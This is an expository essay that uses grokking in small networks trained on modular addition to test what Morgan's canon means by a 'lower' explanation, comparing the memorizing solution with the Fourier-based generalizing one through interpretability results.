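# Memorizing and generalizing solutions in grokking: which is the "lower" explanation?

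## Morgan's canon and networks that generalize late

Morgan's canon is a rule against crediting an action to a higher mental process when a lower one can account for it. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan (1852–1936) proposed it for the study of animals, and researchers in that field still argue about what it means. In machine learning, grokking occurs when a model fits its training examples early but only much later begins to give right answers on examples outside the training set.

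Morgan's canon can be applied to neural networks trained on modular addition, a small arithmetic task. A network can fit its training examples by memorizing them or by using a method that works for every sum, and researchers have examined the internals of such networks to see how they do it. We can therefore ask which explanation of the network's answers is "lower" while knowing how both mechanisms work, which is rarely possible with an animal.

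### The canon and its scale

Morgan's dog learned to open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. Halina (2026) recounts Morgan's explanation in *Morgan's Canon*: the dog first lifted the latch by accident, and this "happy escape" grew into a habit. Fitzpatrick describes two rival accounts in *Against Morgan's Canon*. In one, the animal has an abstract understanding of how the latch works. In the other, it learns by trial and error, merely linking an action to an outcome it wants. Both accounts fit the finished trick, so someone who saw only that might suppose that the dog understood latches.

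The canon is meant for such cases. Thomas (2019), in *Morgan's Canon*, gives its two main wordings. In 1894 Morgan wrote that "in no case may we interpret an action" as the work of "a higher psychical faculty" if we can interpret it as the work of one "which stands lower in the psychological scale". Readers soon misunderstood this, and in 1903 he revised it. He replaced the faculties with "psychological processes", required that the lower interpretation be one a researcher could "fairly" give, and renamed the scale "the scale of psychological evolution and development". He also added a qualification, which Abramson (2023) quotes in full in *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists*, that the canon "by no means excludes" a higher interpretation where "we already have independent evidence" of the higher process in that animal.

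Both wordings presuppose that mental processes can be ordered from lower to higher. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, calls this an implicit hierarchy, which Morgan believed natural selection had produced. The chapters of Morgan's textbook give some idea of the order, starting with the laws of association, moving through memory and the senses, and ending with the perception of relations, conceptual thought and reason. Morgan concluded that animals probably do not reason. But the chapter order doesn't provide a way to measure how high a process is, and later writers have defined the scale in different ways.

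According to Fitzpatrick, "lower" is most commonly read today as less cognitively sophisticated, so that reflexes and basic conditioning are lower than means-end reasoning, and ordinary reasoning is lower than reasoning about one's own mental states. Some behaviorists took "lower" to mean free of mental states altogether. Halina describes one reading on which the lower explanation is the one with the fewest cognitive processes, and another on which it is the one that requires the fewest changes in the animal's ancestry. Those who see the canon as a guard against anthropomorphism, the habit of crediting animals with human traits, take the lower explanation to be the less human-like one. Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, observes that "more sophisticated" typically means "evident in adult humans", which would bring the most common reading close to the anti-anthropomorphic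 one. Morgan's own 1903 wording suggests that lower processes are those that appear earlier in the history of a lineage or in the growth of an individual.

These readings can disagree about a single case. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, so someone who wants to posit as few evolutionary changes as possible might, Halina notes, credit them with human-like causal learning as well as associative learning (forming links between events or between actions and their outcomes). Someone counting processes would class that explanation as higher because it involves more of them.

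Many psychologists have treated the canon as a rule of parsimony, which favors the simplest adequate explanation. Thomas examined 32 history-of-psychology textbooks published between 1991 and 2005 and found this reading in 18 of them. He considers it a plain misreading, and one passage in Morgan is hard to reconcile with it. On the page after the canon, Morgan considers the objection that his rule might lead people to overlook the simplest explanation. He grants that it may well seem simpler to attribute an animal's cleverness to reason than to a complicated history of practical experience, but replies that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". Thomas reports that Morgan supported this with two comparisons. Creation by decree is a simpler account of living things than evolution, and an earthquake is a simpler account of the Colorado canyon than a river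 wearing away rock over long ages. Morgan evidently thought that a lower explanation could be the more complicated one, and if he was right, "lower" and "simpler" need separate tests.

Fitzpatrick distinguishes a strong version of the canon, under which researchers adopt the lower explanation by default, from a weaker one, under which they only refrain from accepting the higher explanation while a lower one remains available. He finds both in Morgan's book. The difference matters a good deal to whether the canon is a sound rule, but researchers can't apply either version until someone has said which explanation is lower.

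*Morgan's canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today* (Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed over 200 comparative psychologists about the canon. According to Halina, who co-authored the survey, the dominant interpretation today is the parsimony one, despite Morgan's warning. The survey also found some gaps between practitioners' views and how the published literature describes them. In particular, practitioners do not appear to think the canon draws a line between associative and cognitive processes, although the literature often frames the debate that way. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), a commentary in the same issue, concludes from the survey that researchers still value the canon but apply it more flexibly and less dogmatically than their predecessors did.

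For *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton (2021) invited about a thousand researchers to answer questions on bias and method, and 210 did. Of these, 38.6% agreed somewhat that the canon is important for interpreting results, and 31.9% agreed strongly, though the low response rate makes these percentages a rough guide. The written comments are more useful here. Sixteen of them qualified or criticized the canon, and one respondent remarked that using it well would require a clear, unbiased understanding of which processes are lower. Another complained that it often conflicts with parsimony arguments drawn from evolutionary trees.

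Voudouris (2025), in *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology*, offers a reason why it has been so hard to rank psychological processes as lower or higher. Psychologists often form hypotheses about animals by analogy, some with human psychology and others with the theory of associative learning. He argues that the apparent divide between associative and cognitive processes is an artefact of these analogies. If so, the labels "associative" and "cognitive" describe where a hypothesis came from, and they are not enough by themselves to provide the ranking that the canon requires.

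### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a whole number p, called the modulus. Hours on a clock work this way with p = 12. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock because 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2. When p = 97, adding 60 and 50 gives 110, so the answer is 13. Each of the two numbers can take 97 values, so the complete addition table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries.

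To turn this into a learning problem, researchers pick a random fraction of the table's entries as training pairs, which the network gets with their answers. The rest are held-out pairs, used only for testing. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compare the task to a Sudoku, since the network has to fill in the blanks of a partly completed table. The network has less information than a person would, because it receives each number as a separate symbol with no internal structure. Nothing in the input indicates that 13 follows 12, or that either is a quantity, so the network has to learn any such relation from the training pairs.

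A neural network is a large arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its basic units, the neurons, each multiply their inputs by weights, add up the products and apply a simple fixed function to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. Layers of neurons turn a pair of symbols into 97 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

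Before training, the weights are random, and the network is right about once in 97 tries. Training improves the weights in small steps. At each step, a program computes the loss on some training pairs, a measure of error that is low when the right answer's logit is well above the others. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This procedure rewards a low loss on the training pairs, however the network achieves it.

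Many experiments add weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights. Power and colleagues used it in most of their runs, and at their usual settings the standard form of the penalty takes a thousandth off each weight at every step. A weight that did nothing to reduce the loss would lose half its size in about 700 steps, but training restores a useful weight as fast as the penalty shrinks it. Weight decay therefore favors ways of fitting the training pairs that need only a small weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

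### Late generalization

Power and colleagues, at OpenAI and Google, first reported grokking. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. Half of the table for p = 97 is about 4,700 pairs, and a network of that size has more than enough weights to store the answers.

Their best-known run trained a network on half of a modular division table. Accuracy on the training pairs was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out pairs showed very little improvement until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only towards step 1,000,000. Anyone who stopped the run at step 10,000 would reasonably have concluded that the network had memorized its examples and would never generalize.

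Division modulo a prime number is closely related to addition. Every nonzero remainder is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying powers of that number means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 3² leaves 2 and 3³ leaves 6, and the product of 2 and 6 leaves 5, as does 3⁵. Power and colleagues point out that multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo 97 therefore has the same table as addition modulo 96, with the symbols renamed. Division corresponds to subtraction in the same way. The renamed tables are equivalent for a network that starts with no information about what the symbols mean. Power and colleagues also tried modular addition, and they found that delayed generalization was typical of all the operations they tried when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize at all. With larger training sets, accuracy on training and held-out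 pairs tended to rise together.

The famous run had no weight decay, so weight decay is not necessary for grokking. The experimenters left it out to emphasize how late generalization can begin. But on another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, weight decay more than halved the amount of training data the network needed, compared with most of the other adjustments they tried. On that same task, when the training set was between 25 and 30 percent of the table, removing one percent of the training data lengthened the typical wait for generalization by 40 to 50 percent.

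For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks did not generalize within the allotted steps, even with training sets of up to 95 percent of the table, and instead effectively memorized their examples. These networks are a useful control because they indicate that a network of this kind can fit a training set by memory alone without going on to generalize.

Researchers later found grokking outside these arithmetic tables. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and removed it from the arithmetic tasks where it first appeared. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in models that are not neural networks, including linear regression, which fits a straight line or flat surface to data.

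### Why the case is a test

Suppose an observer sees only a trained network's answers on the training pairs, and all of them are right. The network may have a memorizing solution, which fits the training pairs but is wrong on most others, or a generalizing solution, which is also right on pairs outside the training set. The observer cannot tell which from these answers, and is in roughly the same position as Morgan's visitor at the garden gate.

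Morgan illustrates this predicament in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* by imagining an intelligent chronometer that studies other timepieces but cannot open them. It can watch their hands and listen to their ticking, but it has to explain what it observes in terms of its own works. It would suppose that every clock runs on a mainspring, since it has never encountered a falling weight or a pendulum. Morgan then allows that physiology gives some access to the works of animals, and he lets the chronometer take the other timepieces apart. It finds that some are much like itself, but it declines to give an opinion on the psychology of the kitchen clock, which has weights and a pendulum.

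Researchers can read every weight in a small network, record the output of every neuron, and change either to see what happens to the answers. Mechanistic interpretability studies networks in this way, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes modular arithmetic among the toy problems on which it developed. Any account of what the weights do is still a hypothesis that needs testing, but the hypotheses here are unusually definite. The memorizing solution ties answers to particular pairs of numbers, while the generalizing solution represents numbers as angles and adds the angles.

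Held-out pairs provide a second kind of evidence, which comparative psychologists also use. In an oddity task, an animal has to pick the object that differs from the rest. It may have the concept of the odd one out, or it may only have a knack for solving each new problem quickly after one try. Thomas explains that success on the first trial of a new problem supports the concept, because the knack helps only from the second trial onward. He adds that one could have chosen between the explanations by parsimony, counting three memory components for the knack and four for the concept, but he thought it more efficient to ask for the extra kind of evidence. A held-out pair is like the first trial of a new problem because the network has no stored answer for it.

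Such evidence can establish which solution a network has, but it leaves open which solution is lower. Nobody needs the canon to choose an explanation for a network that has grokked, because its correct answers on held-out pairs rule out pure memorizing, and its weights provide the sort of independent evidence that Morgan's rider of 1903 allows for. The case is useful for comparing proposed meanings of "lower". Since both mechanisms are known, one can apply each meaning to them and see which mechanism it ranks lower. If the meanings agree, the scale behind the canon looks more like a single scale. If they disagree, the reason cannot be ignorance of the mechanisms.

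Neither solution need involve a mind. A printed addition table holds answers, and two dials geared together can add angles, yet no one credits either device with a mental faculty. "Memorize" describes how the weights relate to the training pairs and does not imply that the network recalls anything. Miller and colleagues found that even linear regression can grok, which is a further reason not to read mental life into the delay. The case is therefore a test of the ranking rule, not of whether networks think. Several of the proposed measures, such as the number of processes or the simplicity of the explanation, do not refer to minds, so they can be applied to mechanisms that may not be psychological at all. A measure of that kind should give an answer for any two mechanisms that can be fully described, and these are two of the best described. The objection that a rule about psychological processes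 does not apply to such mechanisms would be fair if the aim were to apply the canon to networks as Morgan applied it to dogs.

Psychologists have traditionally ranked rote association below understanding a rule. On that ranking, the memorizing solution is lower, and a network moves up the scale when it groks. Do the two solutions rank the same way on the proposed measures?

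## How a network memorizes the addition table

To rank the two solutions, we need to know what each one consists of, and researchers understand the memorizing solution much less well than the generalizing one. One can build a network by hand that stores the answers as a list, but trained networks memorize them in a different way.

### A table made of neurons

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used the modulus p = 113, and several later studies copied its setup. Suppose a network receives the first number as 113 inputs, a₀ to a₁₁₂. The input matching that number is 1 and the rest are 0, which is called one-hot encoding. It receives the second number in the same way, as b₀ to b₁₁₂.

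To store the fact that 60 + 70 leaves a remainder of 17, we add a neuron that computes ReLU(a₆₀ + b₇₀ − 1), where ReLU turns negative totals into zero. For the pair (60, 70), the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the neuron fires. The total is 0 if only one number matches and −1 if neither does, so the neuron outputs 0 in both cases. It fires for exactly one of the 12,769 pairs, and a single outgoing weight to the logit for 17 stores the answer.

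In general, the neuron ReLU(aᵢ + bⱼ − 1) stores the answer for the pair (i, j), and a network with one such neuron for each training pair gets all of them right. The stored answers need not be sums, since moving the outgoing weight from the logit for 17 to the logit for 5 would store a wrong answer in the same way. On a held-out pair no neuron fires, so all 113 logits are tied at zero.

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the table, about 3,830 pairs. The hand-built version would need a separate neuron for each pair, but their network has only 512 neurons, so it cannot work that way. On average, each neuron has to help with at least seven or eight pairs. The network still has room to store the answers, because its neurons have about 131,000 incoming and outgoing weights in total, or about 34 for every training pair.

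*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) describes two kinds of ideal memorizing neuron. A "focused" neuron puts equal weight on the two numbers of a single pair, much like the hand-built one. A "spreading" neuron distributes its weight over many pairs with the same answer, such as (60, 70), (61, 69) and (62, 68). A network with only 512 neurons presumably needs something closer to the spreading kind. But the paper's theorem is about an idealized neuron, so it doesn't establish what a whole trained network does.

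### Networks that only memorize

Memorization is hard to study in a network that groks because the generalizing solution begins to form while the memorizing one is still there. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, avoided this problem by training networks on completely random labels. Random labels follow no rule, so a network that fits them must have memorized them. They found that memorizing more training pairs required a larger weight norm.

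However, a network may not learn quite the same mechanism from random labels as from real sums. In the real table, (60, 70) and (70, 60) have the same answer, but random labels nearly always give them different ones. Varma and colleagues distinguish commutative memorization, which gives both orders the same answer, from non-commutative memorization, but treat the two as one because the difference doesn't matter for their analysis.

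Whether the labels are random or real sums can affect how a network memorizes them. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, point out that a network that applies the same weights to both inputs cannot memorize random labels that depend on the order of the numbers. Real sums avoid this problem because they are the same in either order. A network trained on too few real sums might therefore be a better example of memorization than one trained on random labels. When Nanda and colleagues used only 10% or 20% of the table, their networks had still not generalized after 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs.

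### Where the memorized answers are

One can also look inside a network that groks for the part that memorizes. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) did this in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, using a different task called sparse parity. Each input is a string of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the values at three fixed positions, which the network has to discover. They trained networks of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 examples. At each stage, they looked for the smallest group of neurons that could reproduce the whole network's predictions, removing the neurons with the smallest incoming weights first.

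Before grokking, this took a large, dense subnetwork, but afterwards six or eight neurons were enough. Shortly before the change, the weights of those few neurons started to grow rapidly, while those of the other neurons shrank. Merrill and colleagues concluded that a dense subnetwork that generalizes poorly competes with a sparse one that generalizes well.

This picture does not neatly fit modular addition. In the grokked network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, 433 of the 512 neurons each closely follow a wave of a single frequency. The generalizing solution uses most of the neurons and is sparse only in its number of frequencies.

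Frequencies are therefore a better place to look for memorization. Any list of 113 values, such as a neuron's weights for the numbers 0 to 112, can be written as a constant plus waves of 56 frequencies. After grokking, the main network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five of these. They expected memorized information to spread across all the frequencies, so that deleting those five would do it little harm. They deleted the five from the network's logits throughout training and measured the loss on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 epochs, this loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was fitting its training pairs without the five frequencies. The loss measured without them later rose, as the network came to rely on the generalizing solution.

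The result matches their expectation, but we can learn little from it about how the network stores a pair. The hand-built table would pass the same test, because each of its neurons has a weight of 1 for one number and 0 for all the others, and such a spike is a sum of waves at all 56 frequencies in equal strength. Many other irregular patterns would also spread across the frequencies.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a smaller case that comes closer to ruling out the table. With p = 23, their network had 512 neurons and only about 400 training pairs, so it had enough neurons to use one per pair, although it could not have copied the hand-built table exactly because its neurons lack the constant −1. Yet they describe the memorizing network as a "perturbed Fourier solution", in which all the frequencies in a neuron grow at different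 rates. A collection of spikes would not look like this, which suggests that a memorizing network already contains traces of the generalizing algorithm.

### False answers as markers

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, found a way to separate memorizing from generalizing within one network that does modular addition. They trained a network of 500 neurons on half the table for p = 97, but replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones. No rule produces these roughly 1,650 false answers, so a network has to memorize them to fit them. Accuracy on the held-out pairs, which kept their true answers, indicates whether the network has also learned to add. Without weight decay, the network did both, with accuracy close to 100% on the training pairs, false answers included, and on the held-out pairs.

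Doshi and colleagues then scored each neuron by how nearly its weights form a single wave. The scores fell into two clusters, and the researchers removed neurons one at a time to find out what each cluster did. When they removed the lowest-scoring neurons first, the network gradually stopped giving the false answers but still added correctly. Removing the highest-scoring neurons first reduced accuracy on held-out pairs, while the network kept giving the false answers. This is stronger evidence of what each cluster does than a correlation between scores and accuracy, since removing the neurons changed the answers.

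Weight decay had a similar effect to removing the low-scoring neurons. With enough weight decay, almost none of these neurons were left at the end of training, and the network gave the correct sum even for training pairs that came with a false answer. Its accuracy on the training labels therefore levelled off at about 65%, below its accuracy on pairs left out of training.

Liu and Lu ran similar experiments with p = 113 and found the two kinds of information harder to separate by neuron. They split each neuron's weights into its strongest wave and everything left over, then built one network from the strongest waves and another from the leftovers. Even when 80% of the training answers were false, the first network was nearly perfect on held-out pairs. The second retained most of the false answers and did poorly on held-out pairs. Sorting whole neurons into two groups also helped, but less,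 so a single neuron in their networks can carry both kinds of information. The "memorizing neurons" of Doshi and colleagues may just be those in which the leftovers outweigh the strongest wave.

### Answers to pairs outside the training set

Unlike the hand-built table, a trained memorizer gives an answer for held-out pairs, but that answer is usually wrong. In one run that Varma and colleagues examined in detail, the loss on held-out pairs rose while the network memorized its training pairs, as happens when a network grows more confident in wrong answers.

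Some networks that memorize the training set also answer certain held-out pairs correctly. Merrill and colleagues also trained a transformer on modular addition, and its held-out accuracy before grokking was well above chance. That accuracy matched the share of held-out pairs whose reverse was in the training set. The network had apparently learned that order doesn't matter before it learned to add, so they write that it "is not exactly memorizing". On division, where order does matter, the same kind of network scored near zero before grokking.

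He and colleagues also found correct answers to swapped pairs. This is less surprising because their network starts by adding the encodings of the two numbers, which gives the same result in either order.

Other networks memorize their training pairs without even learning that a + b = b + a. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) gave the two inputs separate weights and trained networks on 30% of the table for p = 97. When the networks first reached 99% accuracy on their training pairs, their accuracy on held-out pairs was near zero. If they had treated both orders alike, it would have been around 30%, because about that share of the held-out pairs appeared in the training set in reverse order.

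A memorizing network can do worse than chance on held-out pairs. In the experiment by He and colleagues, accuracy on these pairs began at about 5%, close to the chance level for 23 answers, and fell to zero early in training. They found that the network first memorizes pairs that appear in the training set in both orders, and that while it does so, its accuracy on the remaining training pairs also drops to zero.

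The layout of the addition table may explain why the network does so badly on unseen pairs. Each answer occurs exactly once in every row and column. With p = 113, adding 70 to 60 gives 17, and adding any other number to 60 gives a different answer. If (60, 70) is held out, 17 is never the answer in training when the first number is 60 or the second is 70. A network that has partly learned which answers go with which single numbers will favor answers that appeared with 60 or 70 in training, all of which are wrong for this pair.

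Some evidence suggests that networks do form links of this kind. Liu and Lu noticed that at the start of training, networks memorize false answers slightly faster than true ones, even though the true ones follow a rule. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trace this to repeated labels. Random answers can repeat within a row, so two training pairs that begin with 60 may both have the answer 5. Strengthening the connection between 60 and 5 then helps with both pairs. True sums never repeat within a row, so strengthening a connection like this helps with only one pair in the row.

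Two networks that have memorized the same training pairs may also give different answers on the rest of the table. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that image networks trained to perfectly memorize the same random labels still differed substantially on images outside the training set. If the same is true of addition, "the memorizing solution" refers to many functions that agree only on the training pairs. Generalizing solutions all give the same answers across the whole table, even when their circuits differ.

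### What "lookup table" leaves out

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical account, calls the memorizing solution a "distributed lookup table" that encodes no general rule. It is distributed because many pairs of numbers share the same neurons, whereas an ordinary table stores each entry separately, so one answer can be changed without affecting the rest. The network also produces an answer for every pair, including pairs it wasn't trained on, while an ordinary table returns nothing for a missing entry.

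"Lookup table" therefore mainly describes the network's behavior, which is correct on the pairs it trained on and unreliable elsewhere. One can describe the generalizing solution in the same way. Varma and colleagues did this in a minimal simulation of grokking, where both solutions were fixed lookup tables. The generalizing table had correct answers for all pairs, while the memorizing table had confident wrong answers for the held-out pairs.

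Researchers have described the generalizing solution much more fully than the memorizing one. Nanda and colleagues wrote down a formula with five waves that accounts for 95% of the variation in their network's logits. Nobody has produced a comparable formula for the memorizing solution, and Varma and colleagues write that "we do not understand the algorithm underlying memorisation". They estimate the memorizing solution's share of the logits by subtracting the waves and counting what remains. They warn that this probably understates the share, because both solutions raise the same logits on training pairs.

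Not knowing how a trained network memorizes the table matters more for some meanings of "lower" than for others. Researchers can measure a trained memorizer's weight norm or accuracy without a description of its mechanism, but they would need one to count its parts or steps. The only complete description available is of the hand-built table, which is at best a stand-in for what a trained network does.

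## How a network computes modular addition with waves

The generalizing solution is much easier to write down. Nanda and colleagues worked it out from the weights of a trained network. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles, and picks the answer whose angle is closest to the total, much as people add hours on a clock face. This method is called the Fourier algorithm, after Joseph Fourier, who showed how to build complicated curves out of simple waves.

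### Adding angles

To add modulo 7, we can space the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle. Neighbors are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart, so 3 is at 154.3° and 6 is at 308.6°. The two angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°. That is the position of 2, which is the remainder when 3 + 6 = 9 is divided by 7. The algorithm doesn't have to divide by 7, because a full turn brings every angle back to where it started.

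The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the point on the circle. In general, the number a has the angle 2πka/p, in radians (2π radians make a full turn). The whole number k is the frequency, which is the number of times the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on goes around the circle before it returns to 0. The example has k = 1. With k = 2, consecutive numbers would be 102.9° apart and the sequence would go around twice. A graph of the cosine against a is a wave with k full cycles.

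The network cannot calculate these coordinates from its inputs, because the inputs are unrelated symbols. It has to store the coordinates in its weights, as a table with one entry per number. The Fourier algorithm therefore also begins with a lookup, but of single numbers rather than pairs.

The network then needs the coordinates of the summed angle. Two trigonometric identities supply them:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

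sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The coordinates of 3 are (−0.901, 0.434) and those of 6 are (0.623, −0.782). The first identity gives −0.562 + 0.339 = −0.223, and the second gives 0.271 + 0.704 = 0.975. These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9°.

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a logit equal to the cosine of the gap between c's angle and the summed angle, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). It can compute this using another identity, cos(x − y) = cos x cos y + sin x sin y. It multiplies the two coordinates it has just computed by fixed weights, the cosine and sine of c's angle, and adds the results. In the example, the answer 2 gets a logit of 1, while 1 and 3 get 0.623, 0 and 4 get −0.223, and 5 and 6 get −0.901. The right answer always gets the largest logit because a cosine is largest when the gap is zero, and this holds for every pair, including those the network never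 trained on.

### Why the network uses several waves

With p = 7, the right answer's logit is 0.377 higher than the runner-up's. With p = 113, neighbors on the circle are only 3.2° apart, and at frequency 1 the runner-up's logit is cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985. The right answer leads by only about 0.0015, so a small error in the network could change the result. Multiplying all the logits by a large number would widen the lead, but that requires large weights.

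When p is prime, choosing a different frequency only rearranges the numbers around the circle, so it doesn't help. At frequency 14, for instance, the closest competitor is 8 places from the right answer. Its logit is again 0.9985, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of 113.

The solution is to add several waves that all peak at the right answer but have their other high points in different places. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail uses the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table gives each wave's contribution to answers at various distances from the right one, assuming all five have equal weight. The totals come from unrounded values.

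| Distance from right answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The strongest wrong answers are 16 places from the right one, in either direction, and score 2.59 against its 5.00. The right answer now leads by 2.41. That is 0.48 per wave, more than 300 times the lead from a single wave. The trained network gives frequencies 42 and 52 about one and a half times the weight of the other three. With those weights, the strongest wrong answers are 22 places away instead of 16, but their logit is still only about half that of the right answer.

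*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of frequencies needed to put the correct answer's logit well above the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By the paper's formula, four frequencies picked at random for p = 113 give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer's logit exceeds every other by more than a tenth of its own value. This is consistent with the four additional networks that Nanda and colleagues trained from different random starting weights, each of which had a different set of three or four key frequencies. McCracken and colleagues note that networks can also learn to use a single frequency, but rarely do.

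### Evidence from a trained network

Nanda and colleagues checked each stage of the algorithm in their main network. The stored table of numbers consists almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and the later stages use five of them significantly. The weights that turn neuron outputs into logits combine ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55%. The cosine or sine of the summed angle accounts for more than 90% of the variation in each of the ten signals that these weights extract from the neurons.

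Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with their five-wave formula, which accounts for 95% of the variation. The loss on held-out pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the 5% that the formula misses seems to be mostly noise.

In this network, 433 neurons each follow a single frequency. Each neuron's output is close to a simple formula in the sines and cosines of the two input numbers at that frequency. Replacing the real outputs with these formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

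Deleting parts of the network's output gives the most direct evidence. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while deleting any of the other 51 did no harm. Keeping only the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%. Removing the ten patterns from the neurons' combined output raised the loss to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

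These tests leave little doubt about which waves the network uses or how it converts them into logits. They give weaker evidence about how it adds the two angles. Nanda and colleagues attribute the addition partly to attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each input symbol contributes to the result, but later studies dispute this.

### Three phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies of the finished network, they could track the memorizing and generalizing solutions separately through its training. They tested for memorization with excluded loss, which is the training loss after deleting the key frequencies. They tested for the generalizing solution with restricted loss, which is the loss after deleting everything except a constant and the key frequencies. Restricted loss is low when the Fourier algorithm is enough to get the answers right.

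Restricted loss stayed high during memorization, which lasted until about epoch 1,400. During circuit formation, which followed and lasted until about epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. This change did not show up in the ordinary measures, because loss stayed low on training pairs and high on held-out pairs.

The held-out loss dropped suddenly only in the third phase, cleanup, which ran from about epoch 9,400 to 14,000. Nanda and colleagues attribute cleanup to weight decay, which removed the rest of the memorizing solution because the Fourier circuit needed smaller weights. During training, the network did better with only its key frequencies than with all of them, so it could already add, but the remains of memorization were interfering with the right answers. The accuracy curve therefore makes the change look much more abrupt than it was.

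Restricted and excluded loss only work in hindsight, because one has to know which frequencies the network will end up using. The three phases recurred in the four other networks. All five networks had finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

He and colleagues also divide grokking into three stages, memorization and then two stages of generalization. In their smaller network, for p = 23, the weight norm was still growing during the first stage of generalization, even as weight decay removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron. Weight decay became the dominant force only around step 10,000. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, the sum of squared weights was already falling during circuit formation. The Fourier circuit can evidently form whether the weight norm is growing or shrinking.

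### The Clock and the Pizza

The identities for the summed angle require products such as cos x cos y. Products are awkward for a ReLU neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs before doing anything else. Attention can compute them because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers with p = 59, one with normal attention and one with attention fixed at a constant value so that it could not compute these products. Both networks learned to add and placed the numbers on circles. The researchers concluded that the first used the algorithm described above, which they call the Clock, and that the second used a different one, which they call the Pizza.

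The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. The point halfway between 9 and 7 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs sum to 4 modulo 12, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Every sum has its own line through the center, so the network can find the sum by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The region closest to a given line consists of two opposite slices, which give the algorithm its name.

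In symbols, the midpoint is

cos(πk(a − b)/p) × (cos(πk(a + b)/p), sin(πk(a + b)/p)).

The part in brackets is a point at half the summed angle. The factor in front can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the far side of the center. To get from here to the summed angle, the network has to ignore the sign and double the angle. Absolute values do both, since they discard signs and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. They are also easy for this kind of network, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting logit is approximately

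|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

This is the Clock's logit multiplied by an extra factor, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle and is the same for every answer c. The factor is near 1 when the numbers are close together and zero when they are directly opposite, which leaves all the logits tied. On a clock face, for example, the midpoint of 11 and 5 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7. The first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 8, but averaging loses the information needed to tell them apart.

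If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. With p = 59 and frequency 1, two numbers that are 29 apart have a factor of about 0.027, so even a little noise could change the network's answer.

Several circles work better than one because numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in their Pizza network, it got 32.8% of all pairs right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. Their Clock network got every pair right with three. The Pizza network also had three "accompanying" circles at double the original frequencies. Doubling a frequency brings opposite points together, so these circles work best on the pairs that the original ones handle worst. They contributed little to the finished network, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that they formed early in training and then shrank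 under weight decay.

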